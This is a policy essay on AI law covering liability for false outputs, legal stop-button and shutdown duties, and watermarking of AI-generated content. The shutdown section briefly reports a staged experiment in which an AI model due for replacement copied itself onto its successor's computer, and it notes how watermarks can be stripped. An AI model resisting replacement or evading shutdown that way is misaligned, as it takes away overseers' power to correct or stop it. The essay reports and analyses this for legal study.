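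The phrase implies that a model's output is true until a state interferes with it. But after its first stage of training, a model produces likely text, whether true or not, and developers alter its outputs for months before anyone can buy it. Many outputs are also neither true nor false, such as a hiring tool's score of 62 for an applicant, which is a prediction or a judgement. If the tool gives applicants lower scores because of the race their names suggest, a developer who corrects this alters the outputs without making them less truthful.

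The FTC avoided most of this difficulty by focusing on consumers' expectations rather than truth. Its proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), released for comment in July, applies the long-standing federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under the proposal, a company may break the law if it steers its system towards undisclosed objectives that users would not expect, even to comply with a state law. Clear and prominent disclosure would avoid the problem.

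According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC says that hallucinations caused by technological limitations generally do not raise the same concerns as deliberate, undisclosed distortion. The agency thus treats hallucination as an accident and uses that idea to decide what it will pursue. If a chatbot gives a wrong historical date because its training data lacked the right one, the FTC would normally leave the company alone. If the company trained the chatbot to adjust history for political reasons and did not say so, the same wrong date could be evidence of deception. Spencer Fane (2026), a law firm, adds that a company could still be liable for overstating how rarely its system makes mistakes.

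Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, calls the distinction between steering and hallucination "a sensible limiting principle" and wants the FTC to expand it. The distinction is sensible up to a point, since a ban on every error would ban the product. But the work of Kalai and colleagues suggests that many errors fit both categories. A developer that selects models by their share of right answers is pursuing a design objective that users rarely hear about, and this leads to more confident guesses. The FTC could treat those guesses as a technical limitation or as the result of an undisclosed objective.

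Sayyed criticises the proposal for never defining accuracy. A request for advice about a marriage, unlike a factual question, may have many good answers rather than one right one. He also objects that the FTC exempts undisclosed safety refusals while its examples of improper steering all concern left-wing aims. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a civil-liberties group, wants the proposal withdrawn because it would have a government agency judge which AI outputs are accurate enough, which the group says violates the First Amendment.

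The order's original aim of overriding state laws has fared badly. The International Center for Law & Economics knows of no state AI law that would prevent a company from obeying both the state and the FTC. For example, a company could follow Colorado's rules and tell its users that it does. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* concludes that the proposal sets out a fairly aggressive theory for regulating AI companies but doesn't meaningfully argue for overriding state law. Even if finalized, the proposal would be a policy statement, which doesn't bind companies or courts.

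### Duties to be accurate

In April 2023, China's internet regulator published draft measures on generative AI that required generated content to be true and accurate. No company could have complied, because a model that never states a falsehood would have to refuse most questions. The final measures, published that July, instead require providers to take effective steps to improve the accuracy and reliability of the content. They still forbid false and harmful information that other Chinese laws prohibit, so the change reduced companies' responsibility for ordinary errors more than for politically unwelcome ones.

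The EU's AI Act also does not require AI outputs to be true. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their instructions must state that level and how the provider measured it. This duty applies to providers of systems for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so it usually does not cover a general chatbot that makes up a crime.

Even for the systems it covers, a great deal depends on the measure. Suppose two systems face the same 1,000 questions:

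| | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer | Share of all questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 600 | 400 | 0 | 60% |
| System B | 590 | 60 | 350 | 59% |

A provider that reported only the last column would make System A look slightly better, although System A gives almost seven times as many wrong answers. The Act requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and other ways of measuring accuracy. If these measures count a refusal as an error, a duty to be accurate could increase hallucinations.

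Li, Yi and Chen (2025) object more broadly to accuracy as the goal, because a model can mislead people without stating anything false, for instance by leaving a question ambiguous, repeating a bias or steering many users towards the same opinion. They are right that a duty of accuracy does not address these harms, but that is a reason to add other rules. The duty is still needed when, for example, a chatbot falsely calls someone a murderer.

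The GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, requires personal data to be accurate and requires companies to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. In 2024 noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong birthday for a public figure and that OpenAI had said it could block the data but not correct them. Such errors are hard to correct because they come from the model's tendency to produce a wrong date, not from a stored record that someone could edit.

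In 2025 noyb filed another complaint, on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his sons. The answer also included true details about his family and home town. OpenAI displays a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but noyb argued that a company can't satisfy a duty of accuracy by warning people that its output may be wrong.

The GDPR protects only human beings. A company with the same grievance has to use other law, as two German publishers found in 2026.

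### Checking before use

Courts have held lawyers responsible for checking that the decisions they cite were not invented by AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 under an existing rule that lawyers must make a reasonable inquiry before signing a court document. In 2024, the American Bar Association advised that lawyers must check AI output as thoroughly as the task requires.

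Courts have not needed to define hallucination, because a lawyer's duty concerns the content of the brief and applies equally if a trainee invented the citation. In 2023, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit proposed a special certificate about AI use, but it dropped the idea the following year.

The arrangement works because a lawyer can look up a citation in a minute and has a licence to lose. A homeowner who reads that a local builder faces fraud charges doesn't have the lawyer's databases and owes the builder no duty.

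### What a warning is worth in court

Most chatbots carry a notice that they can make mistakes, but it doesn't tell users which answers are wrong, and the answers themselves give little help. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Doubt was a poor signal even when it appeared, since 64% of the answers that expressed it were wrong, compared with 40% of those that didn't.

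In the United States, warnings helped OpenAI win the first major defamation case over ChatGPT. A journalist had asked it to summarise a lawsuit, and it replied that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, holding that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because ChatGPT had told him that it could not open the document and OpenAI warned users about errors. The journalist soon found that the claim was false and never published it.

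The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was harmed. The case is therefore weak authority for the idea that a notice protects a company whoever the reader is, and it involved only one sceptical reader, whose job included checking facts.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a stronger claim to have been harmed. It sued Google in 2025 after Google's AI output falsely stated that the state attorney general had sued the company. Its founder, Justin Nielsen, said it was "damn near impossible" to win back customers who had seen such a warning, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Google's search box also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who typed the company's name.

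Consumers have an easier case when a company's chatbot misinforms them about the company's products. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

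In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another, so the link to the correct policy did not help the airline. It decided the case without any information from Air Canada about how the chatbot worked. The blogger Graham King suggests that the chatbot's version of the policy was closer to what a humane airline would offer, which may explain why Moffatt had no reason to doubt it.

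### The Munich judgment

The Munich regional court examined warnings and links most fully in LG München I (2026), its 28 May ruling on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. In January, someone searched for the name of a Munich publisher together with the German word for a fraud scheme. The overview described the publisher as known for disreputable practices and included claims that it lured people into subscriptions and billed them after phone calls that never took place. The publisher and its subsidiary said the overview had confused them with other businesses.

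Google argued that it had only gathered other people's information, and pointed to real complaints from the publisher's customers. It also relied on the AI label and the links to sources. The court rejected these arguments, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* (2026). An overview looks like a complete answer, and most people read it like a headline, without following the links. A newspaper can't escape liability for a false headline by correcting it in the article underneath.

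Following the links would not have settled the matter, because some of the claims, including the connection with other companies, appeared on none of the cited pages. This gave the court a further reason to treat the overview differently from ordinary search results. The publisher could not sue the cited websites for claims they had not published, so if Google also counted as a mere intermediary, the publisher would have had nobody to sue. The court's reasoning did not rely on the word "hallucination", so it did not need to decide whether the error was an accident.

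The publishers complained to Google on 2 February, but a search eight days later still produced much the same text. Later versions of the overview warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company that appeared in a similar context online. Google attributed the change to machine learning. Whatever the cause, the correction shows that Google's system could give a better answer to the same question.

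The court ordered Google to stop making most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation, and refused a small part of the request. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* reports that the ruling is a preliminary injunction and that Google plans to appeal, saying that the case concerns narrow errors. German law allows such an order without proof of fault, which Walters had to show in Georgia. The two results are also less contradictory than they look because Walters wanted money for a statement that one person had read and disbelieved, while the publishers wanted to stop a public statement.

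Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court took a different view of AI summaries, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). It held that users understand them as summaries of other websites, and it refused to treat them as the search engine's own commercial statements. But the case concerned trademarks and unfair competition, so it doesn't settle whether a false accusation against a company in an AI summary counts as the search engine's own statement.

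Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach and thinks Munich's could lead to "overly restrictive content moderation". Search companies might stop summarising complaints about any business, including fraudulent ones.

### Who pays for the error

The laws and rulings give the job of dealing with a falsehood to different people:

| Duty | Example | Who has to act | What an individual false statement leads to |
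|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | The accuracy figures required by Article 15 of the AI Act | Provider of a high-risk system | Usually nothing, if the figures were honest |
| Reduce errors | China's final 2023 measures | Provider of a generative AI service | Usually nothing, if the provider took effective measures |
| Correct or erase | GDPR | Company responsible for the personal data | A right to have it corrected or erased |
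| Check before use | *Mata v. Avianca* | The lawyer who signs | A fine for the lawyer |
| Stop or compensate | The Munich judgment, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The company that presents the answer | An injunction or damages |

Only the last of these makes the company that chose the design pay for a particular wrong answer. Liability works like the penalty L in a test, because a wrong answer is penalized and "I don't know" is not. If a general notice at the bottom of the screen excuses the company, the penalty returns to zero and guessing is again the better strategy.

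The penalty can also be too high. A company that earns very little from one search but faces a large fine for any false statement about a business will decline to answer even when it is almost certainly right. Part of the Munich reasoning suggests a more moderate rule, under which the search company should check whether the sources support a disputed statement once someone complains, even if the violation isn't obvious. That check is much easier than guaranteeing every answer in advance, and it would have caught the invented connection between the publisher and the other businesses. It would do less for Wolf River Electric, whose customers may have gone elsewhere before the company knew what Google's AI had told them.

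## What happened when laws asked for a stop button?

The Munich court ordered Google to stop publishing false statements almost four months after the publishers first complained. Some lawmakers wanted a quicker remedy that would let a person halt an AI system while it is still doing damage. The idea comes from the red emergency stop buttons on factory machines, and American politicians often call it a kill switch.

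A factory stop button works because the machine stands in one place, somebody works beside it, and engineers have decided in advance how it should stop. Cutting the power is right for a circular saw, but a robot arm that loses power may drop the engine block it is holding. The European Union's machinery regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), has separate rules for normal, operational and emergency stops.

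### What there is to stop

Many computers can run copies of the same model at once, so "stopping the AI" can mean four different things:

| What someone halts | Who can do it | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| One session | The user, or the organisation running the system | Every other copy, and the effects of anything already done, such as a payment |
| A service | The company that runs the model for its customers | Any copies outside the company's control |
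| A training run | The developer, or the owner of the chips | Saved versions of the partly trained model |
| Released weights | Everyone who holds a copy, acting separately | Any copy whose holder refuses or never hears of the request |

Ending one session is easy but may achieve little. It would hardly have slowed July's attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of agents. Withdrawing a service affects every customer at once, including those who have built their own products on the model. Stopping a training run harms almost nobody, because the model usually has no customers yet and the developer can restart from the last saved version.

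The fourth kind is generally impossible. When a developer publishes an *open-weight* model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own computers. The developer can take down the download page, but it cannot shut down copies already downloaded. A switch in the software that loads the model would not help, because the weights are only numbers and someone else can write a different program to run them.

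### A literal button in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", an overseer must be able to interrupt the system through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it "in a safe state".

The person with the button works for the deployer. At Ana's lender, that might be the manager who copied the computer's answer. The manager could stop the lender from using the scoring system, but couldn't stop another bank from using the same system.

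Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a computer recommends. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. But a manager who has to clear 100 applications a day may have the authority to stop the system and no time to consider whether to do so.

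A stop button would also do little for Ana. If the manager pressed it, other applicants would have to wait, and the decision to refuse her would stand. The power to disregard, override or reverse a particular output, which Article 14 also lists, would be more useful to her. When the harm comes from a single decision, a check before anyone acts protects people better than a stop button. Article 14 requires such a check for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Deployers may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for police, migration and border authorities.

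Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica (2026), in *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight*, dismiss the stop button as a product of "sci-fi-inspired techno-imaginaries" and call human oversight an "institutionalized fiction". They argue that overseers see an image on a screen made for human eyes, while the system works on strings of numbers that only machines can read. They also cite research in which people trusted automated decisions too much.

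Santuber and colleagues' account of where the stop button came from is incomplete, since EU machinery law had rules on emergency stops before the AI Act. The claim that oversight is a fiction goes too far. They themselves cite findings that people have caught automated systems' mistakes, and an overseer does not have to read the numbers to notice that a system has rejected every applicant from one town. But their warning about excessive trust does apply to the button, because someone who believes the output has no reason to press it.

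No provider has to supply a stop button yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 14, along with Article 13, to December 2027 at the earliest. Systems already on the market when the article starts to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A lender could therefore keep using an older scoring system without a stop button for years.

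The same regulation removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of Article 14, so the stop-button requirement no longer applies directly to the kind of equipment that stop buttons came from. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The copies nobody could recall

California's SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Legislators rewrote the definition of that phrase twice in the summer of 2024.

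The bill's wording in early June meant stopping a model, including all copies and derivative models, on every computer held by its developer or by anyone who operated a large computing cluster. It excluded copies obtained under a standard licence offered to everyone without negotiation. Open-weight models usually come with such a licence, so the bill already exempted many downloaded copies, but few programmers would have recognised the language as an exemption.

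The California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret". It complained that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might be liable for uses they did not control, which would make it harder to release models openly. Its objection appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. The committee proposed amendments letting developers put the shutdown capability in the hardware that trains or runs a model, and promised that downloaded models would "not contain an immutable kill switch".

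The metaphor probably made this quarrel worse. A switch goes wherever its machine goes, so a "kill switch" sounds like something hidden in every downloaded copy. The bill required the developer to be able to stop a model from running, which the developer could do by turning off its own computers.

The committee's new definition described a full shutdown as stopping "any of" three things: the training of a covered model, a covered model, or all derivatives the developer controlled. Read literally, a developer that could stop only its training runs would have complied. The definition also didn't say whose copy of a covered model had to be stopped. The final version, reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), corrected both flaws by defining a full shutdown as stopping all three and limiting the duty to models and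 derivatives "controlled by a developer".

The duty then fell on the right party, because a developer has authority over its own servers and usually knows the most about how its model behaves. But the developer of an open-weight model could have complied by switching off its own copy while thousands of others kept running. The amendments made the duty possible to perform by excluding the copies that were hardest to control.

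The final bill instead dealt with those copies before release. A developer could not publish a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon that caused mass casualties. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm from derivatives, including those it did not control. The final bill therefore largely resolved the Chamber's complaint about shutdown, but not its complaint about responsibility for other people's uses. The bill's position was stronger on that second point, because if nobody can recall a model after publication, the developer's last good chance to prevent harm is before it publishes.

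The bill would also have required cloud companies that operated computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or operate models, if the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. It defined a cluster partly by a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips at the rate the European Commission uses. The operator would have had to record who the customer was and assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model. It could turn off the machines, but it would have depended on the customer or the authorities to know whether the model was misbehaving.

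The bill also did not say when anyone should use the capability. Each developer would have had to describe in its own safety protocol when it would shut a model down. Under the June version, the attorney general could have asked a court to order a full shutdown or deletion of the weights in response to harm or an imminent threat. The final version replaced these explicit remedies with a general power to seek injunctions. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide how far that power went.

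### From a duty to a disclosure to nothing

When SB 53 reached the same committee in July 2025, its members proposed a much weaker requirement. Large developers would have had to disclose whether they could fully shut down a model after a critical incident, but they would not have had to be able to do so. The disclosure would have applied only to developers who kept control of their models. The committee's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), states that open-weight models "cannot be fully shut down under any circumstance".

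Such a disclosure would have taken a company about one sentence to write. It would have let the public compare companies, and a developer that had to publish that it lacked the capability might have decided to build it.

The final law does not include the disclosure. In September the Assembly recast the bill as the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, according to a later California Legislature analysis, *SB 53* (2025). In AGORA's copy of the enacted *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer's safety framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, which include "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" but not shutdown.

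Under the enacted law, a model that evades its developer's control is one possible source of catastrophic risk. A developer may have to report a loss of control to the state, but does not have to show that it could have regained control.

A voluntary promise to shut a model down can still bind a company. Large developers must comply with their own published frameworks, so one that promises to suspend a model under certain conditions could be penalized for breaking that promise. It could also remove the promise if it published the revised framework and a justification within 30 days. These rules give companies an incentive not to make such promises.

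### Montana's vanishing shutdown

Montana's lawmakers began with a more practical duty than California's. *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), which Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced in January, mainly aimed to limit government restrictions on people's use of their own computers. It also covered critical infrastructure run wholly or partly by AI, and put the duty on the deployer, such as the company running a power station.

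The deployer had to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. It needed someone ready to take over, but it did not have to switch off the model itself. The deployer has authority over its plant and knows what depends on it, so it is better placed than a distant developer to decide how the plant should stop.

Zolnikov's bill required deployers to consider disruptions to infrastructure "when enacting a full shutdown", a phrase the bill neither defined nor used anywhere else. The clause seems to come from California's SB 1047, which had a nearly identical one.

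Zolnikov himself asked for the amendment that replaced the shutdown duty, according to the Montana Legislature's copy of the amended bill. The governor signed that bill, *SB 212* (2025), on 16 April.

| | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Any AI that controls critical infrastructure | Only "critical" AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision" |
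| Power to stop | Able to disable the AI's control and revert to people | None required |
| Planning | A policy with a fallback, reviewed and tested every year | A "reasonable" policy that considers recognised standards |
| Timing | No date given | After the system is in use, with no deadline |

The act's definition of the systems it covers may have narrowed it more than the missing shutdown duty did. The act does not define "consequential decision", a term Colorado uses for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It also exempts AI intended for "a narrow procedural task". A dam operator could argue that software opening the gates makes no consequential decision in Colorado's sense, or that moving a gate is a narrow procedural task. A judge might reject both arguments, but a law about infrastructure should not leave the question open.

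The change also affects what other officials in Montana may do. Under the act, government restrictions on private computing must serve a compelling government interest. The introduced bill's example of such an interest was ensuring that people could shut down AI-controlled infrastructure and take back control. The enacted version replaced this with ensuring that a facility develops a risk management policy. An agency could still defend a shutdown rule, because the list of examples is not exhaustive, but the act would not expressly support it.

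The law changed more than the description of the bill did. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), last updated in January 2026, still lists the bill as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". Even the introduced bill did not require that, since it was meant to keep the infrastructure running without the AI.

### Who presses the button, and what happens next

Suppose software at a water plant has adjusted the chlorine every minute for three years without a fault. One night a sensor begins to read too low, so the software adds chlorine until the reading returns to normal. The operator on duty has a stop button and the authority to use it, but she sees a normal reading on her screen and has no reason to press it.

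Suppose a second instrument alerts the operator and she presses the stop button. If the pumps stop along with the software, untreated water may flow into the mains, which could be worse than too much chlorine. A safer design would close the outlet and supply the town from stored water while someone tested the supply and set the dose by hand. Engineers would have to build that in beforehand, and the operator would need to remember how to set the dose.

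Even a system designed to reach a safe state can choose the wrong one. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then tried to pull over out of the traffic, which is normally sensible after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet.

A stop button also works only if the machine does not interfere with it. The committee's analysis of SB 53 describes a staged experiment in which an AI model due for replacement copied itself onto the computer meant for its successor. Against such a model, turning off the hardware, as SB 1047 allowed, is safer than a button on a screen, because the command does not pass through the model. But if a copy has reached somebody else's computers, the developer cannot turn it off, just as it cannot turn off copies of a model whose weights it has published.

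Defenders of shutdown duties can accept most of this and still argue that the duty makes companies plan. To build a shutdown mechanism that leaves a water plant safe, a company must work out what depends on the software, who would notice a fault and who could take over.

The strength of this reply depends on the wording of the law. Montana's bill as introduced supports it best, because it required a fallback and a yearly test. SB 1047 would have made developers write down their conditions for a shutdown and consider the effects on infrastructure. Article 14 requires a safe state but no rehearsal, so a provider could design a good procedure that nobody at the deployer has tried. Montana's enacted law lets the planning wait until the AI is already running the plant.

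This kind of planning is expensive because the water company has to keep paying people who can run the plant by hand, and it may have bought the software partly to avoid paying them. If it lets them go, it will still have a stop button, but it may not be able to run the plant after pressing it.

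## What did "watermark" and "nutrition label" require in practice?

Someone watching a video of a flood may not know that AI generated it, and a doctor reading a risk score may not know how well the software behind it works. Lawmakers have promised the viewer a "watermark" on AI-generated content and the doctor a "nutrition label" on software that makes medical predictions.

Paper mills make a watermark by varying the thickness of the sheet, and anyone can see it by holding the paper up to the light. A banknote's watermark is a sign that the note is genuine, so forgers try to copy it and shopkeepers distrust notes without one. On AI content, a watermark is a sign that the content is artificial, so people who want to deceive try to remove it. The absence of a watermark doesn't show whether a picture is real, because the picture might be a photograph, come from a generator that adds no watermark,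 or have had its watermark removed.

### Four techniques with one name

In policy debates "watermark" can mean any of four things:

| Technique | How someone finds it | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible notice, such as "AI-generated" in a corner | By looking | Cropping or covering it |
| Signed metadata, a note stored in the file alongside the picture or sound | With any program that reads the standard | A screenshot, or a website that discards the note |
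| Hidden pattern, made of tiny changes to many pixels | With a detector built for that pattern | Heavy editing, or having another AI model redraw the picture |
| Statistical pattern in the choice of words | With the secret key that produced it | Rewriting or translating the text |

A signature on metadata shows whether anyone has altered the metadata, but cannot stop anyone from deleting it. Anthropic attaches signed metadata to the image files its Claude models produce, using C2PA, an industry standard that camera makers also use.

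A word-pattern watermark is in the model's choice of words, with nothing attached to the text. A language model writes one token at a time and usually has several acceptable candidates. In the simplest scheme, the generator uses a secret key and the preceding word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes the green words slightly more likely. After "The soup was", the candidates might be "hot", "warm", "salty" and "cold". If "warm" and "salty" are green, the model becomes slightly more likely to choose one of them. The division changes for the next word, so no word is always favoured.

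A detector with the same key can repeat every division and count the green words. A person writing without the key would use green words about half the time by luck. For a passage of *n* tokens with *G* green ones, the score is:

z = (G − n/2) ÷ √(n/4)

This is the excess over half, measured against the variation that luck normally produces. Suppose the watermark raises the share of green words to 60%:

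| Tokens | Green words expected by luck | Green words with the watermark | z | Share of unmarked texts that would score as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 15 | 1.0 | 21% |
| 200 | 100 | 120 | 2.8 | 0.3% |
| 400 | 200 | 240 | 4.0 | 0.004% |

If somebody then rewords half of the 200-token passage, the count falls to about 110, which roughly 9% of unmarked texts would reach. In practice the count falls further, because each new word also changes the division for the word after it. Some text is hard to mark even before anyone edits it. After "The capital of France is", the model has only one good candidate, so the key can't affect the choice.

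Google's SynthID-Text, which Anthropic adapted for Claude, draws several candidates as usual and uses the key to run a knockout tournament among them. In its gentler setting, this changes only the source of the randomness, not the odds in any single answer. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares it to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of a die. The moves are as random as before, but someone who knows pi can check later whether the players used it.

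Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the tournament out, just as they could leave out a stop switch.

### From a company promise to Article 50

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would develop ways for users to know when content was AI-generated, "such as a watermarking system". President Biden's executive order that October defined watermarking as embedding information that is "typically difficult to remove". This definition fits some hidden patterns fairly well but not metadata, and it treated durability as part of what a watermark is while developers were still trying to achieve it. It did little harm, because the order asked officials for reports and guidance and did not require companies to mark anything.

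Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act, as published in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 50 AI Act Transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, requires providers to ensure that AI-generated audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable" as artificial. Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". The article doesn't use the word "watermark", but Recital 133 lists watermarks as one option, alongside metadata, logs and other methods. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, says no existing technique meets all four criteria, so without further guidance a company and a regulator could argue for years about what was feasible.

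The code of practice that the European Commission published in June 2026 introduced specific techniques. Signatories must mark most content with at least two layers, signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Text outside a file, such as a chatbot's answer, cannot carry metadata, so it needs just a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. The code doesn't mention C2PA, but IPTC believes no other technology fits the code's description of signed metadata.

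The code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to convince national authorities that its own method is adequate. By the end of July about 190 organisations had signed, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the European Commission. Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026) explains that the Commission's guidelines let a company rely on a single technique if it meets the four criteria. The statute sensibly names the result and leaves the technique to a document that is much easier to revise.

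China's labelling measures, by contrast, require visible labels on specified kinds of content and identifiers in file metadata. They have been in force since 1 September 2025. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) notes that they also impose duties on platforms that distribute content and forbid malicious removal of the labels. Companies in China know exactly what to do, but identifiers stored in metadata are among the easiest marks to lose.

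California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, distinguishes most clearly between visible and hidden disclosures. It applies to generators with more than a million monthly users. Their providers must put a hidden "latent" disclosure in images, video and audio, let users add a visible "manifest" one, and provide a free detection tool. The act does not cover text. Legislators moved its start date from January to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply.

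| Text | Hidden mark | Visible label | Does it name a technique? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Provider, from 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market | Professional users, for deepfakes and some published text | No |
| EU code of practice | Metadata and watermark, or watermark alone for loose text | EU icon or an equivalent | Yes |
| China's measures | Provider, in metadata | Required for specified content | Yes |
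| California's SB 942 | Provider, for images, video and audio | Provider must offer it, and the user may decline | No |

Suppose a hobbyist in France generates a realistic video of a mayor taking a bribe and posts it under a false name. The generator's provider has to hide a mark in the file, but the hobbyist does not have to label the video. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that the Act excludes personal, non-professional activity. Viewers therefore depend on the platform to find the mark and show them a label. An advertising agency that made the same video would have to label it visibly, and the hidden mark would not meet that requirement.

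### What the platforms do with the marks

Platforms often fail to detect the marks in AI-generated files, and sometimes they destroy them. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 images and videos with ten popular generators and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in September 2026. Fifteen of the files carried signals that free tools could read. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads. Instagram did best, with 14 of 17, and X worst, with 7 of 17. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, both of which contained it.

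When the researchers downloaded their posts again, most of the original signals were gone, but those that Google's and OpenAI's detectors use had survived. This is a good argument for the code's two layers, since ordinary processing had removed much of the metadata but not the hidden patterns.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also searched the four platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump" and checked 500 of the posts by hand. Only 33% of the posts they judged to be deepfakes had a label applied by the platform. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The sample is small and identifying deepfakes takes judgement, so the 33% is a rough estimate, but it shows a large gap in labelling.

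Some improvement is likely. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) found adequate watermarking in only 38% of 50 widely used image generators, but the duty did not yet apply. The September test also fell within the grace period for older systems, which ended on 2 December. Providers now face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Platforms' obligations are weaker, because the EU's Digital Services Act lists prominent labels only as one measure that very large platforms might take against systemic risks.

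Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labelling some AI content made people more inclined to believe misleading AI content without a label. Viewers were using the label to tell real from fake, as they would use the mark on a banknote, and so trusted whatever lacked it. The hobbyist's unlabelled video would therefore look more genuine on a site that labels a third of its deepfakes than on one that labels none.

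### What a text watermark can prove

When Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text, many users complained that this would spoil the writing, particularly code, and let the company trace them. Some said anyone could remove the watermark, while others said nobody could. A tool advertised as removing it received more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

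Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models. Watermarked prose differed from unmarked prose no more than two unmarked runs of the same model differed from each other. The watermark didn't affect one model's code, while the other's passed its tests 60.7% of the time with the watermark and 63.8% without it. These results give little support to the complaint that watermarking lowers quality.

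Detection was the main weakness. When set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts, the detector caught 39% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens and 56% to 59% of those of 400. The code of practice begins to require a watermark at 200 tokens. Companies may get better results from stronger settings or a trained detector, but outsiders can't check because no company has published its configuration.

The detector did barely better than chance on computer code. Nemecek and colleagues assume that code must be as detectable as any other AI output, and conclude that outsiders cannot tell whether companies meet that requirement. But the Commission's guidelines exclude source code from the marking duty, which removes most of the legal problem but does not help anyone trace AI-written code.

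Even a correct detection proves less than the word "watermark" suggests. Anthropic says its detector can show only that Claude was probably involved. If a student wrote an essay in Polish and had Claude translate it into English, the mark would run throughout, because Claude chose every English word. If Claude only corrected the spelling, there would be too few changes for the mark to be detected. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who used Claude to tidy up their own drafts might mark them as AI, which is a real risk if Claude rewrites the text.

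The student may also have trouble contesting the result. The code lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers, because the results are less reliable than for images. Each detector recognises only its own company's key. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) lists the accepted methods, such as a shared tool or a public "signpost" in the content that shows which detector to use.

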